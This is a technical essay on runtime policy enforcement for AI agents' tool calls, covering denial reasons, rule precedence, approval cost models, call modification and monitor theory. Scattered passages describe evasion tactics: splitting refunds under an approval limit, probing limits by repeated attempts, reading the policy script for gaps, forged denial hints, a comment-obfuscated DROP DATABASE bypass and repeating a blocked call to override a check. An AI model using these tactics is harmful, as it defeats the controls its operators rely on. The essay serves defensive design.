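A demonstration on the technology publishing site HackerNoon shows how an agent can use a denial to plan its next step. It connects the agent framework OpenClaw to the policy language Cedar. An enforcement point intercepts each tool call just before execution and sends it to a separate service, which evaluates it with Cedar. If the policy permits the call, the tool runs and the agent receives its result. Otherwise, the tool does not run, but the agent's session continues. The agent receives a structured result with the reason for the denial and, where appropriate, hints about what would be allowed. It can then choose a safer action, ask for clarification, seek approval or give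 up the goal.

The policies are simple. They permit safe reads, protect certain resources from changes, and permit some previously denied actions once further conditions are met. The policy service needs only two kinds of decision because the agent plans what to do after each one. The demonstration shows that the connection works with existing software. The article gives no measurements, so it does not establish that agents finish more tasks or make fewer bad attempts when a denial includes a reason.

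There is still a strong argument for including a reason in the denial. Suppose the shop's agent requests the full customer export and receives only "request failed". The cause could be a network fault, a badly formed request or a policy rule. Retrying is sensible after a network fault, so the agent may repeat a call that will never succeed. It may also try another tool or look for other credentials, as in Errico's example of an agent that meets a permission error. From a response such as "denied by policy; exports may contain only the columns the report needs; do not retry unchanged", the agent can tell that a policy blocked the request and what to request instead.

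Where the check is placed limits how useful its message to the agent can be. Framework code can return a structured result directly to the agent, and a gateway can put one in its reply. A kernel monitor can usually only make a system call fail, which looks to the agent like an ordinary fault. This is another reason to put the main check elsewhere and keep the kernel monitor for calls that get past the main check.

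Anthropic lets a hook add text to Claude's context and advises writing that text as facts rather than commands. Text that resembles an out-of-band system command can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection, and Claude then shows the text to the user instead of treating it as context.

### What a reason can give away

Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds over $500, and the system includes that limit in its message to the agent. An agent under an attacker's influence could then split a $2,400 refund into five refunds of $480 to avoid needing approval. A message stating only that the refund needs a manager's approval would still let an uncompromised agent know what to do, without including the limit.

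An agent that can keep trying can soon find the refund limit, even if the denial omits it. By halving the range each time, it could locate a limit between $0 and $1,000 to within $10 in about seven attempts. The attempts below the limit would pay out real refunds and leave a record, but the shop would do better to apply the limit to the total refunded on each order. Splitting a large refund into smaller ones would then fail even if the attacker knew the rule.

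Technical details can leak by accident. When a Claude Code hook blocks a call through its exit code, the model receives the script's error output and the command that ran the hook. That command may include the policy script's path, so an agent that can read files might open the script and look for cases it doesn't cover. Errico also warns that error messages can expose fragments of data through stack traces, which record where a program failed. In a customer-facing system, the agent may repeat such details to the customer. If the shop suspects fraud on a payout account, the response to the agent need not include which signal raised the suspicion.

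Attackers can also imitate denials. In one of Errico's examples, a search tool returns no results, followed by a fake system message with instructions to delete old files to fix a storage problem. A forged denial could use the same method, with a "hint" to upload a file before trying again. The enforcement point would still check the upload, but the agent should not treat a hint as permission. A system can reduce both risks by keeping the full explanation in the receipt and sending the agent only a short message from a fixed list that gives the general reason and an approved next step.

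## Writing rules that select one decision

A call can match several rules at once, but Errico requires the policy engine to return exactly one decision. Policy authors therefore have to write the rules and also decide which one takes precedence when two conflict.

### The parts of a rule

An AARM rule's match condition can test the tool, the operation, the parameters, the identities behind the call, and anything the system has recorded about the session. Along with its condition, decision and priority, a modify rule has a transformation that produces the call that will run.

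In the online shop, the rule for oversized customer exports could look like this, in a notation close to Errico's:

```
policy: trim_export
match:
  action.tool == "customers"
  AND action.operation == "export"
  AND action.params.columns NOT SUBSET OF context.report_columns
decision: MODIFY
modify: keep only the columns in context.report_columns
priority: 200
```

The list in `context.report_columns` has to come from the shop's reporting software. If the agent supplied it, a manipulated agent could list every column and the rule would never match.

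The shop's other calls need rules too:

| The call matches when | Decision | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| It would delete any part of the ledger | Deny | 1000 |
| It changes a payout account and the ownership check is pending | Defer | 300 |
| It changes a payout account and the check has failed | Deny | 300 |
| It changes a payout account and the check has succeeded | Allow | 300 |
| It would bring the refunds on one order above $500 | Step-up | 200 |
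| It exports only the columns that the report needs | Allow | 100 |
| It refunds a real order and keeps the total at $500 or less | Allow | 100 |
| It is any call at all | Deny | 0 |

The last rule catches calls that nobody thought about, so the shop also has to write rules that allow everyday calls such as order lookups, or the agent could not do its job. The payout change needs three rules because a policy that defers a call also has to cover what happens when the check finishes.

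In this table, a higher number takes precedence. Errico's sample rules appear to use the same convention, since they give priority 100 to the rule against emailing outsiders after reading personal data and 1000 to the ban on dropping a database.

That ban also shows how a match condition can be too literal. It searches a database query for the word "DROP", white space, and the word "DATABASE". Many databases treat a comment as white space, so `DROP/**/DATABASE` would do the same damage without matching the rule. It would be safer to also remove the agent's right to drop databases and keep the text pattern as a backup.

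### When rules disagree

Errico requires the system to defer a call in three situations:

- A rule refers to part of the session context that is still empty.
- Matching rules with the same priority give conflicting decisions.
- The system calculates a confidence score, and the score falls below the operator's threshold.

Suppose the shop's fraud team adds a rule that denies refunds to accounts less than a week old, and gives it priority 200. A $2,400 refund to a three-day-old account now matches both this rule and the one that requires a manager's approval, so the system defers it. More information won't help, because the rules themselves conflict. Unless someone steps in, the call waits until its deadline and then fails. This is safe, but the customer waits needlessly. The receipt shows the reason, so the shop can find the conflict and give one rule a higher priority.

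An engine that applies the empty-context condition literally will defer too many calls. Even an order lookup would wait for the ownership check, which is irrelevant to it, because the payout rules refer to that check. An engine should defer only when the missing fact could change its decision. A misspelled field name also causes needless delays, since the field stays empty and all calls that depend on it wait until they time out.

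XACML, the older access-control standard, treats missing facts more precisely. When the decision point cannot evaluate a rule, it records whether the rule could have produced a permit, a deny or either. A combining algorithm, which turns several results into one, then uses that record. Under the algorithm that OASIS calls deny-overrides, one definite deny makes the final result a deny, even if the decision point could not evaluate other rules.

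The policy author chooses the combining algorithm, and the choice can change the outcome. Suppose one rule permits a $300 refund on a real order, and another denies refunds to accounts that a fraud service has flagged. If the fraud service is down, the decision point cannot evaluate the second rule.

| Method | Result for the $300 refund |
|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Indeterminate, because the answer could be permit or deny |
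| Permit-overrides | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit |
| First-applicable | Depends on which rule comes first |
| AARM | Defer |

Deny-unless-permit allows the refund because one rule permits it, despite the algorithm's strict-sounding name. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm*, a vendor's documentation page, explains that the algorithm is meant to hide NotApplicable and Indeterminate results so that the caller always gets a permit or a deny. That makes the enforcement point simpler to build but hides the failure of the fraud check.

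Evaluation order can matter even when it does not affect the decision. Under permit-overrides, OASIS lets an engine process rules in any order and stop at the first permit, but warns that the obligations returned can vary as a result. If one permitting rule required the shop to redact an export and another did not, the export might sometimes run without redaction. An ordered version of the algorithm avoids this by evaluating rules in the order they appear in the policy.

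None of these algorithms covers all five AARM decisions, but the shop could extend deny-overrides by ranking the decisions in the order deny, defer, step-up, modify, allow. Two modify rules could still conflict, for instance if one removes the email column and the other masks it.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a shorter rule order for systems that only allow, deny or ask a person. The system checks deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends whatever remains to a person. A broad allow rule can therefore bypass the approver by accident. If the shop allowed "refunds on real orders" without an upper limit, the $2,400 refund would never reach the manager.

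### Semantic distance as a sign of intent

Errico's drift score, which he calls semantic distance, compares the embeddings of the request and the action. Each embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, and the score depends on the angle between the two:

d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

Here r₀ is the original request and aₙ is the current action. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles, which usually means the texts have little in common. In Errico's customer-data example, the session context contains a distance of 0.72. This value is illustrative, not measured, and we can't tell whether it is high without calibration.

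The measure is weak evidence of intent because it compares the topics of texts, and a harmful action can have the same topic as the request. "Email the sales report to the leadership team" and "email the sales report to a competitor" differ by a few words. A $40 refund and a $2,400 refund on the same order would probably have almost identical embeddings. If a customer falsely claims that a mug was broken and asks for a refund, the agent's call matches the fraudulent request.

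A legitimate action can also look distant from the original request. An agent asked to summarize sales might have to query a table with an obscure technical name or delete a temporary file. An attacker who controls part of an action, such as the body of an email, might reduce the distance by adding words from the request.

Errico acknowledges several of these limits. He recommends checking that the embedding model gives meaningful results for structured calls, and calibrating it on action sequences known to be harmless or malicious. For future research, he asks whether reliable classifiers of intent are possible, or whether some attacks will always look the same as legitimate work.

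He also recommends tracking drift across the session, for example with a running maximum or a moving average. In an invented example, three actions have a distance of 0.2 and a fourth has a distance of 0.9. The running maximum rises to 0.9 and stays there, so one odd but harmless step makes the rest of the session look suspicious. A moving average that gives the newest action a weight of 0.3 rises only to 0.41, so a single harmful step may go unnoticed.

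Errico estimates that computing an embedding may also add tens to hundreds of milliseconds per action, far more than Faramesh typically takes to make a whole decision.

A cautious policy would use semantic distance only to make a decision stricter. A high distance could escalate an otherwise allowed call to a person, but the policy would not allow a call it denies by default just because the distance is low. To allow such a call, the system should rely on facts it can check, such as whether the user who requested a deletion owns the records.

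### A cost rule for allow, deny and step-up

The $500 refund limit contains a judgement about when a manager's time is worth spending. A simple cost model makes that judgement explicit. It covers allow, deny and step-up. It leaves out modify, which produces a different call with its own costs, and defer, whose value depends on what the system can learn by waiting. The letters below are unrelated to those in the earlier formulas:

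- p is the chance that the call is harmful.
- B is the benefit if a good call runs.
- L is the loss if a harmful call runs.
- c is the cost of one review.
- m is the share of harmful calls that the approver misses.
- f is the share of good calls that the approver refuses.

The expected value of each decision is:

- Allow: (1 − p)B − pL
- Deny: 0
- Step-up: (1 − p)(1 − f)B − pmL − c

With step-up, a good call brings its benefit, and a harmful call causes its loss, only if the approver accepts it. The shop pays for the review either way.

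If the system can only allow or deny, it should allow the call when p is below B/(B + L). Adding step-up replaces this single cutoff with two:

- Step-up is better than allow when p > (fB + c) / ((1 − m)L + fB).
- Step-up is better than deny when p < ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − f)B + mL).

In an invented example, a good call is worth $50, a harmful one costs $5,000, and a review costs $4. A careful approver misses 20 percent of harmful calls and refuses 5 percent of good ones, so m = 0.2 and f = 0.05. The lower cutoff is 6.5/4,002.5, or about 0.16 percent, and the upper one is 43.5/1,047.5, or about 4.15 percent. Step-up is the best decision between the two cutoffs. Without it, the system would switch from allow to deny at 0.99 percent.

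Now suppose the approver accepts almost everything, missing 90 percent of harmful calls and refusing 1 percent of good ones. The range in which step-up is best shrinks to between about 0.90 and 1.00 percent. The expected values at three levels of risk show why:

| Chance of harm | Allow | Deny | Step-up, careful approver | Step-up, careless approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $44.95 | $0 | $42.45 | $40.95 |
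| 1% | −$0.50 | $0 | $33.03 | Less than $0.01 |
| 5% | −$202.50 | $0 | −$8.88 | −$181.98 |

At 5 percent, even the careful approver lets through enough harmful calls to make denial the better choice. When a call is dangerous enough, it is therefore better to deny it when in doubt than to ask a person.

The formulas also give a limit on what a review may cost. Step-up is the best decision for some value of p only if:

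c < (1 − m − f) × BL/(B + L)

With these numbers, BL/(B + L) is about $49.50. A review by the careful approver is worth up to about $37, and one by the careless approver up to about $4.46. If m and f add up to 1, as they would for an approver who tossed a coin, even a free review would not help. The value of a step-up rule therefore depends on how often approvers make mistakes, which experiments can measure.

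The model treats those error rates as fixed, but they may depend on the rule. Huang and Zhou warn that people who see too many approval prompts start clicking "approve" by reflex. If a wider step-up range sends more calls to the same manager, m may rise, and the range in which step-up is justified may shrink.

The shop can do this calculation once and write the result as a fixed limit, so the system doesn't need to repeat it for every call. The loss from a fraudulent refund is roughly the amount refunded, so the first formula can give the amount at which approval becomes worthwhile. With the careful approver, the same review cost and benefit, and an assumed fraud rate of 1.6 percent, that amount is about $505, so the shop's $500 limit would be reasonable. If the fraud rate were 1 percent, the limit should be about $810.

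### Earlier versions of this trade-off

Researchers in pattern recognition studied a similar choice decades ago. When an image is unclear, for example, a program that reads handwritten digits can guess the digit or pass the image to a person. Passing it on is called the reject option. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimal rule for when to reject and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version of the problem, in which the aim is to minimize expected loss.

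The cost rule becomes a reject option of this kind if the approver never makes a mistake. With m and f both zero, step-up is best when the review costs less than both pL, the expected loss from allowing the call, and (1 − p)B, the expected benefit lost by denying it. In the invented example, step-up would then be best for any p between 0.08 and 92 percent. The careful approver's upper cutoff is 4.15 percent, so a system that assumed perfect review would send a person many calls that it should deny.

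Research on "learning to defer" drops this assumption. In that field, to defer means to hand a case to a person, which AARM calls step-up. The developer trains a system to decide which cases to hand over, based partly on how well the person is likely to handle each one. A refund manager at the shop may be good at spotting a false damage claim and poor at judging a database query. The manager's values of m and f would then differ between the two kinds of call, and the shop should send the manager only the refunds.

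*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), a precedent from access control, proposed replacing yes-or-no decisions with a scale of risk. The researchers, from IBM and the US Department of Defense, were responding to complaints that rigid rules kept intelligence agencies from sharing information. Staff worked around the rules with improvised exceptions, which often needed slow human approval and left the organization unable to tell how much risk it had taken on.

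Cheng and colleagues define risk as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage, which is pL in the cost rule. The system allows access below a "soft boundary" on the risk scale and denies it above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it allows access with measures to reduce the risk, such as closer auditing or running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can do. An organization can move the boundaries when its tolerance for risk changes.

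In this middle range, unlike in step-up, the access goes ahead without waiting for an approver. The closest AARM decision is modify, at least when the measure changes the call or its permissions. More auditing would help little with the shop's $2,400 refund, because the money would be gone by the time anyone read the log.

The boundaries depend only on risk, so Cheng and colleagues account for benefit separately, by giving each employee a risk budget. Each access in the middle range reduces the budget by the amount its risk exceeds the soft boundary. Managers then compare each employee's results with the risk used and reward those who used it well. The paper also suggests a market in which employees could buy and sell units of risk.

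An agent has no salary or career at stake, so the rewards would not motivate it in the same way. A budget could still limit how much risk an agent takes in one session. But the system does not charge for accesses below the soft boundary, so an agent could make many small risky calls without using any of its budget. Cheng and colleagues write that the organization's total risk always stays below the sum of all the credit limits. That can only be true of the risk the system charges for, not the risk from accesses below the soft boundary.

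### When the probability of harm is unknown

All of these methods need an estimate of p, but good estimates are rare for an agent's calls. Harm is uncommon, so showing that it is uncommon enough takes a lot of data. If a system has run n similar calls without any harm, a common rule of thumb puts the 95 percent upper limit on p at about 3/n. To show that p is below the 0.16 percent cutoff in the invented example, the shop would need about 1,850 harmless calls in a row.

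Past calls may also be a poor guide to future ones. The shop sees results only for calls that ran, so it learns little about the ones it denied. An attacker who finds a way to manipulate the agent can suddenly raise p from nearly zero to nearly one. Semantic distance does not solve this, because a distance of 0.72 does not mean a 72 percent chance of harm. Converting distances to probabilities would require a record of how often calls at each distance proved harmful.

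The careful approver also makes errors in p matter less, because the range for step-up is wider. A call with a true risk of 1 percent still goes to a person if the shop's estimate is between 0.16 and 4.15 percent. With the careless approver, the estimate would have to fall between 0.90 and 1.00 percent.

Cheng and colleagues accept that any probability they assign is a guess, but argue that every access policy is a guess too. They start by ranking accesses by how likely each is to lead to misuse, which is often possible even when nobody knows the probabilities. The shop might rank a refund to the original card lowest, a refund to a new card higher, and a refund to a new card after a change of address highest. The policy author then assigns probabilities that rise with the ranking, and adjusts them with experience without having to change the ranking.

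The value of the damage can also be uncertain. Cheng and colleagues take this value from existing classifications such as "Secret" and "Top Secret". *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, 2010) extends the approach to labels that are uncertain or change over time. For instance, the shop's quarterly results are sensitive until it publishes them.

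Many designers avoid estimating p and sort actions by whether they can be undone. Huang and Zhou classify actions by reversibility and by impact, meaning how much damage a wrong action would do. Strictly speaking, both are about L and neither measures p. They can still guide the decision, because the size of the loss determines how precisely anyone needs to know p. These are the cutoffs for the careful approver at three levels of loss, with the other invented numbers unchanged:

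| Loss if the call is harmful | Allow when p is below | Deny when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| $20, to restore a deleted record | 35% | 84% |
| $5,000 | 0.16% | 4.15% |
| $500,000 | 0.0016% | 0.043% |

If the shop can undo a mistake for $20, it should allow almost any ordinary call, and a rough guess at p is enough. If a mistake would cost $500,000, it should allow a call only if fewer than about one in 60,000 such calls is harmful, and it would need a very long record to show that. A policy author who knows only the size of the loss can therefore reasonably allow calls that risk $20, and deny calls that risk $500,000 or send them to a person.

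Reversibility can be hard to judge. Errico separates effects into reversible, irreversible and cascading, where a cascading effect triggers others in connected systems. The shop can change a payout account back, but it may never recover a refund sent to the wrong account in the meantime. Reading data leaves the database unchanged, but the shop cannot undo the disclosure of 12,000 addresses to an outsider. A deleted record that stays recoverable for 30 days is lost if nobody notices the deletion within that time.

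## Modifying a request before it runs

The cost rule doesn't cover modification, because a modified call has its own benefit and risk. The shop's customer export is still useful with some columns removed, but reducing a refund leaves the customer short of money. A policy author therefore has to work out which parts of a call the system can change while still doing what the requester wanted.

### Kinds of change

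A system can narrow a call's parameters, mask data in the request or the result, issue a narrower credential, or redirect the call to a less risky operation. These invented calls from the online shop illustrate each kind:

| Change | The agent proposes | The system runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer rows | `orders.list(customer=118)` | `orders.list(customer=118, limit=50)` |
| Lower amount | `shipping.buy_label(order=5521, max_price=80)` | `shipping.buy_label(order=5521, max_price=20)` |
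| Fewer recipients | `email.send(to=[finance, partner], file=sales)` | `email.send(to=[finance], file=sales)` |
| Masked request | `ticket.create(text="Card 5500 0000 0000 0004 declined")` | `ticket.create(text="Card ending 0004 declined")` |
| Masked result | `customers.read(id=118)`, which returns a full phone number | The same call, but the agent sees only the last two digits |
| Narrower credential | `orders.read(id=5521)`, with a key that can also edit orders | The same call, with a key that can only read orders |
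| Redirection | `email.send(to=customer, text=reply)` | `email.create_draft(to=customer, text=reply)` |

Lowering `max_price` for the shipping label is safe because it is a ceiling. If a suitable label costs $15, the agent buys the same one with or without the lower limit. If the cheapest suitable label costs $30, the purchase fails and the agent can ask for a higher limit. Such limits work only if the tool enforces them, and Errico treats tools that ignore parameter constraints as outside AARM's control.

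Masking works only if the recipient can do without the hidden data. An agent cannot phone a customer if it sees only the last two digits of the number. Replacing an identifier with a token, as in Tallam's example, helps only if the tool can work with the token. Masking a result happens after the call has run, so it limits what the agent learns but does not prevent the call's effects.

Redirection changes a request the most, because a different operation runs. The system can save a reply as a draft instead of sending it, do a dry run, which reports what a call would do without doing it, or run the call in a sandbox. The agent has to know about the switch. If the draft tool just reports success, the agent may tell a customer that a reply is on its way when it is still a draft.

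### Limiting permissions: the Narrow primitive

A narrower credential leaves the call unchanged but limits what it can do. Under Errico's optional requirement, credentials expire quickly and cover only the operation at hand. To test this, an assessor submits a read request and checks that the credential does not allow writes. Narrowing the credential protects against a tool that does more than its parameters indicate, provided that the service behind the tool checks the credential.

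Tallam's Narrow primitive removes permissions from the agent itself. This alone would not trim the export, because a database would usually reject a query that names a forbidden column. The agent would get an error instead of a file without that column.

A policy that uses Narrow should also state when the permissions return. Tallam's definition applies the reduced permissions to subsequent checks, but the accompanying example restricts them for only one tool call. If the shop followed the example, its agent could request the phone numbers in the next call.

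Narrow also requires more from the surrounding software than a parameter change does. The system has to reduce an agent's permissions mid-task and pass the change to every component that checks them. If a database still accepts an old key, the restriction has no effect there. Tallam reports that the core of a reference implementation handled reduced permissions correctly in every trial, but leaves evaluation with live agents to future work.

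### The customer export from start to finish

Suppose the agent asks to export seven columns for a report that needs three. The export tool turns the list of columns into a database query:

```
SELECT name, email, phone, address, region, signup_date, total_spent
FROM customers
```

Four of the columns are not on the reporting software's list, so the shop's `trim_export` rule removes them:

```
SELECT region, signup_date, total_spent
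FROM customers
```

The file still covers all 12,000 customers, but it no longer contains their names or contact details.

The system should deny the call if the transformation removes every requested column. If the agent had asked only for names and phone numbers, the list of columns would now be empty, and an export tool might treat an empty list as a request for all columns.

The system then evaluates the new call as though the agent had just proposed it. `trim_export` no longer matches, but the rule that allows exports of the necessary columns does. That rule takes precedence over the rule that denies everything else, so the call may run.

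Re-evaluation adds little here, but it can catch side effects of a change. If the system redirects an email to a drafts folder that all staff can read, a rule about shared folders may match the draft even though it did not match the email. Trimming the export a second time changes nothing (f(f(a)) = f(a)), but two rules could undo each other's changes indefinitely, so the system should limit the number of rewrites and deny the call when it reaches the limit.

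The tool must then receive exactly the call that passed. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) examines a similar problem in agent software, where the action that runs differs from the one that was approved. In its tests, five controls prevented 60 effects outside the approved scope. It advises developers to bind the action that the software will use, not just the record of its approval. In the shop, a component that added default columns after the second check would make the call that runs differ from the one that passed.

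Finally, the agent receives the file with a notice:

```
status: completed with changes
columns returned: region, signup_date, total_spent
columns removed: name, email, phone, address
reason: exports contain only the columns the report needs
rows: 12,000 of 12,000
```

The agent can now write the report without guessing why the columns are missing, and can tell the user that it contains no contact details. The receipt should include both the call the agent proposed and the call that ran. The session context should also distinguish between them. Otherwise, the system might label the session as having read personal data and block the agent from emailing the finished report to a partner.

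### What the theory of program monitors guarantees

Researchers studied monitors that stop or change a program's actions long before language-model agents existed. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies that forbid some bad event that the program cannot make up for later.

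One of Schneider's examples is a policy against sending messages after reading a file, which resembles AARM's rule against emailing outsiders after reading personal data. A policy that every paying customer must receive the service is not a safety property. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking payment, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) extended the analysis to monitors that edit a program's actions. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add them, and an edit automaton can do both. AARM's modify decision is an edit of this kind because the system suppresses the call a and inserts a′ in its place.

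Ligatti and colleagues require two things of a good monitor. Let P be the policy, σ the sequence of actions that the program attempts, and σ′ the sequence that the monitor lets through:

- Soundness: P(σ′) always holds, so the outside world sees only permitted behaviour.
- Transparency: if P(σ) holds, then σ′ is equivalent to σ, so the monitor preserves the meaning of behaviour that was already permitted.

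Policy authors can test whether a rewrite is transparent in this sense by applying it to calls that already comply. `trim_export` passes because it leaves a three-column export unchanged. A rule that adds `limit=50` to every order search fails if the policy permits the full search, because it changes the result for any customer with more than 50 orders. A rewrite can pass this test even if nobody is told about the changes it makes to other calls.

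Whether editing can enforce more policies than halting depends on how strictly the monitor must preserve compliant behaviour. If the monitor may replace a compliant sequence of actions with an equivalent one, an edit automaton can enforce any policy in the framework that Ligatti and colleagues use. In one of their examples, a shopper must pay for any apples taken. If the shopper takes the apples first, the monitor holds that action until the payment follows, then releases both. A halting monitor could not do this, because it would have to allow or block the taking of the apples before knowing whether the shopper would pay.

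The stricter standard, which Ligatti and colleagues call precise enforcement, requires the monitor to release each action of a compliant program before it considers the next. Under this standard, all four kinds of monitor can enforce only safety properties if the program can attempt actions in any order. Ligatti and colleagues write that it is usually the right standard for interactive programs that need a result before they can continue.

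Most agents wait for the result of one call before choosing the next. For these agents, modifying calls probably enforces few policies that a halting monitor could not. It does let the task continue after a bad call, but so does a denial that leaves the session running. Modifying the call therefore mainly saves the agent from writing the smaller call itself.

A monitor may also be unable to make an edit. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) sorts actions into those a monitor can both insert and block, those it can only insert, those it can only block, and those it can only observe. For instance, the shop's system can block a refund approval that carries a manager's digital signature, but it cannot create such an approval without the manager's key.

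Soundness and transparency barely constrain what should replace a forbidden action. Ligatti and colleagues construct a general-purpose edit automaton that lets through only the longest permitted beginning of a bad sequence. Later researchers developed "shields". *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes these as monitors that replace actions and are generated algorithmically from safety properties. A replacement can satisfy a safety property and still be useless to the person who asked for the original action.

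### Valid calls that nobody asked for

Suppose a policy author at the shop tries to save the manager's time by capping large refunds at $100 instead of sending them for approval. The agent proposes a $2,400 refund for a returned sofa, and the system changes the amount:

```
Before: refunds.create(order=5530, amount=2400)
After:  refunds.create(order=5530, amount=100)
```

The new call is well formed, and it passes re-evaluation because it is below the shop's $500 limit. The payment provider accepts it and the tool reports success. If the claim is genuine, the shop still owes the customer $2,300, and its records may now show the order as refunded. If the claim is fraudulent, the shop has given the fraudster $100.

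The monitor has met the soundness requirement, since the policy permits a $100 refund, but a refund of $1 or none at all would also have met it. Transparency does not rule out these outcomes either, because it only protects calls that already comply. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that a call can have the correct format but the wrong argument.

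The survey also warns that a retry may repeat a change that has already happened. If the agent noticed the shortfall and asked for the rest, the system would pay another $100. After four such payments, the order's total would be $500, and the next request would go to a manager.

Changing a request for data can also cause harm. Suppose a customer has placed 73 orders and the system limits the search to 50. If the agent doesn't know the list is incomplete, it may understate the customer's spending or refuse a valid refund because the order isn't listed. It could do more damage if asked to delete the accounts of customers with no recent orders, because customers missing from a truncated list would look inactive.

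The result should therefore include the true total, such as "50 of 73 orders", and a way to request the rest. If the agent needs only the customer's total spending, the database can calculate it from all 73 orders without returning any of them. *Soteria* (2026), a system for planning and enforcing an agent's actions, checks each tool's result against a postcondition, a condition that must hold after the call. The shop could also require, as a postcondition, that the number of orders returned match the number found.

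Tallam's version of modify makes this kind of mistake more likely, because it returns the changed call to the agent "as if it had been the original". This may be harmless when a token works as well as the identifier it replaces. But if a search is truncated, the agent would have no reason to suspect that someone else had set the limit.

### When a change is safe

These failures suggest four conditions for running a modified call:

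- The change adds no authority. The new call can do nothing that the original could not have done. An empty column list that returns every column fails this condition.
- It keeps the purpose. The requester would accept the result as part of what they asked for, which is not true of the $100 refund.
- The system re-evaluates the new call, and the policy allows it.
- The agent and the user learn what changed before they rely on the result.

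With E(a) as the set of effects that a call could have, the conditions on authority and re-evaluation are:

E(a′) ⊆ E(a) and π(a′, C) = ALLOW

Taken strictly, the condition on authority rules out many redirections. For example, it rules out saving an email as a draft in a shared folder instead of sending it, because sending the email would not have created a draft there. The shop can still use drafts if it separately gives the agent permission to create them in that folder.

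Purpose is harder to check, because the system cannot reliably infer what the requester would accept. The policy author can decide in advance which parameters may change and in which direction:

| Parameter | Permitted change | If that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Export columns | Remove columns the report does not need | Deny if none remain |
| Number of search results | Lower it and report the true total | Deny and suggest a narrower search |
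| Maximum price of a shipping label | Lower it | Let the purchase fail |
| Email recipients | Remove one that the task does not need | Deny if the message depends on that person |
| Refund amount | None | Step up to a manager |
| Payout account | None | Defer until the ownership check finishes |

When a change fails one of the conditions but a smaller call might still be useful, the system can deny the call and suggest an alternative. The agent then decides whether the alternative would serve its task. If it submits a new call, the system checks that call from the beginning. This takes an extra step, but the system never pays out an amount that nobody requested.

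In 2000, Schneider considered a similar response, in which the monitor notifies the program of a violation so that the program can take a different step. He noted that a monitor that must always respond this way could enforce fewer policies than one that may also terminate the program, because some policies leave no acceptable next step. An authorization system should therefore still be able to end a session.

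AARM does not include these safeguards. Errico requires systems to support modify but describes it in one line, as "Action proceeds with transformed parameters". He lists four requirements for step-up and eight for defer, on matters such as timeouts and what approvers can see. He does not require a system to re-evaluate a modified call or to tell the agent about the change. Receipts must record the decision and the parameters, but he does not say whether that means the original parameters, the new ones or both. His test for receipts covers allowed, denied, deferred and stepped-up actions, but not modified ones. A system could therefore cap the $2,400 refund without telling anyone and still meet the requirement for modify.

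### Evidence on blocking and repair

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) reports that most systems focus on detecting or blocking unsafe behaviour. It says future systems should, among other things, retry tool calls with corrected parameters. Several designs from 2026 take an intermediate approach, in which the system blocks a call and the agent works out the correction.

When *Soteria* blocks a call that departs from a verified plan, the agent can consult a worklist of the plan's intended next steps. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes an earlier system, TRIAD, which can return "update" as well as "proceed" or "refuse". After an "update" decision, the agent receives written feedback and revises its unsafe plan.

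*AgentLTL* (2026) can return a structured error that the agent may use to correct its call. In another setting, it blocks a call with a warning but runs it if the agent's next call is identical, treating the repetition as a deliberate override. This may be reasonable for advice about how to do a task, but as a security rule it would let a manipulated agent export every customer's phone number by repeating the blocked call.

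An agent may also respond to a block by trying another method. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) presents ARGUS, a system that keeps enforcing security requirements when an agent changes its plan after a tool fails. The host system defines these requirements in contracts, so the agent cannot remove them by switching tools. For example, before a file changes, ARGUS checks that an identical copy of the original exists instead of assuming it does because a backup tool ran. If the shop applied the same principle, its column limit would cover direct database queries as well as the export tool.

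*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested how blocking calls affects whether agents complete their tasks. Small Python functions checked a call's arguments and the state of the database before the call ran. The benchmark's tools permitted calls that broke the policy, and the score depended on the final state of the data. Adding the checks could raise task success because they stopped calls that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task unrecoverable.

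The checks in that experiment blocked calls rather than rewriting them, so the result does not show that automatic repair works. It does suggest that a bad rewrite could be worse than a denial. The $100 refund would leave a silent error in the shop's records, much like the errors the checks were meant to prevent.

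## Asking a person to approve one action

Reducing the $2,400 sofa refund would underpay the customer, but the shop does not want an agent to pay out that much alone. Its policy returns a step-up decision, so the refund waits for a manager, who may take minutes or days to answer. Meanwhile, the agent may submit a different call, the warehouse may correct its records, or the shop may change its policy, so the manager's approval alone is not enough for the system to pay the refund.

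### From the held call to the payment

The enforcement point first stores the complete call. It sends nothing to the payment provider and returns only a pending status to the agent. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) call for an immutable snapshot of every policy-relevant part of the request in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. Errico requires the system to capture the identities behind a call when the agent submits it and to keep them for deferred calls. A call that waits for a manager needs the same treatment, so that a payment made on Monday is still linked to the employee who asked for it on Friday.

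The system then chooses an approver. The approver has to be someone other than the agent and, for large payments, preferably someone other than the employee the agent is acting for, so that nobody approves their own request. Banks call this separation of roles maker-checker control. Tallam applies it to a bank's agent that makes transfers for customer-service representatives, by escalating each transfer before it goes out.

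A rule can name the approver. In one of Millstone and colleagues' sample policies, an update to a critical issue in a ticket tracker waits up to an hour for the on-call lead to approve it. Other cases need a check on the approver's authority. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a junior underwriter, an employee who decides which risks an insurer accepts. The underwriter can use the approval tool but has no authority to accept a property insured for $8.2 million. A system that checked only access to the tool would accept the underwriter's approval.

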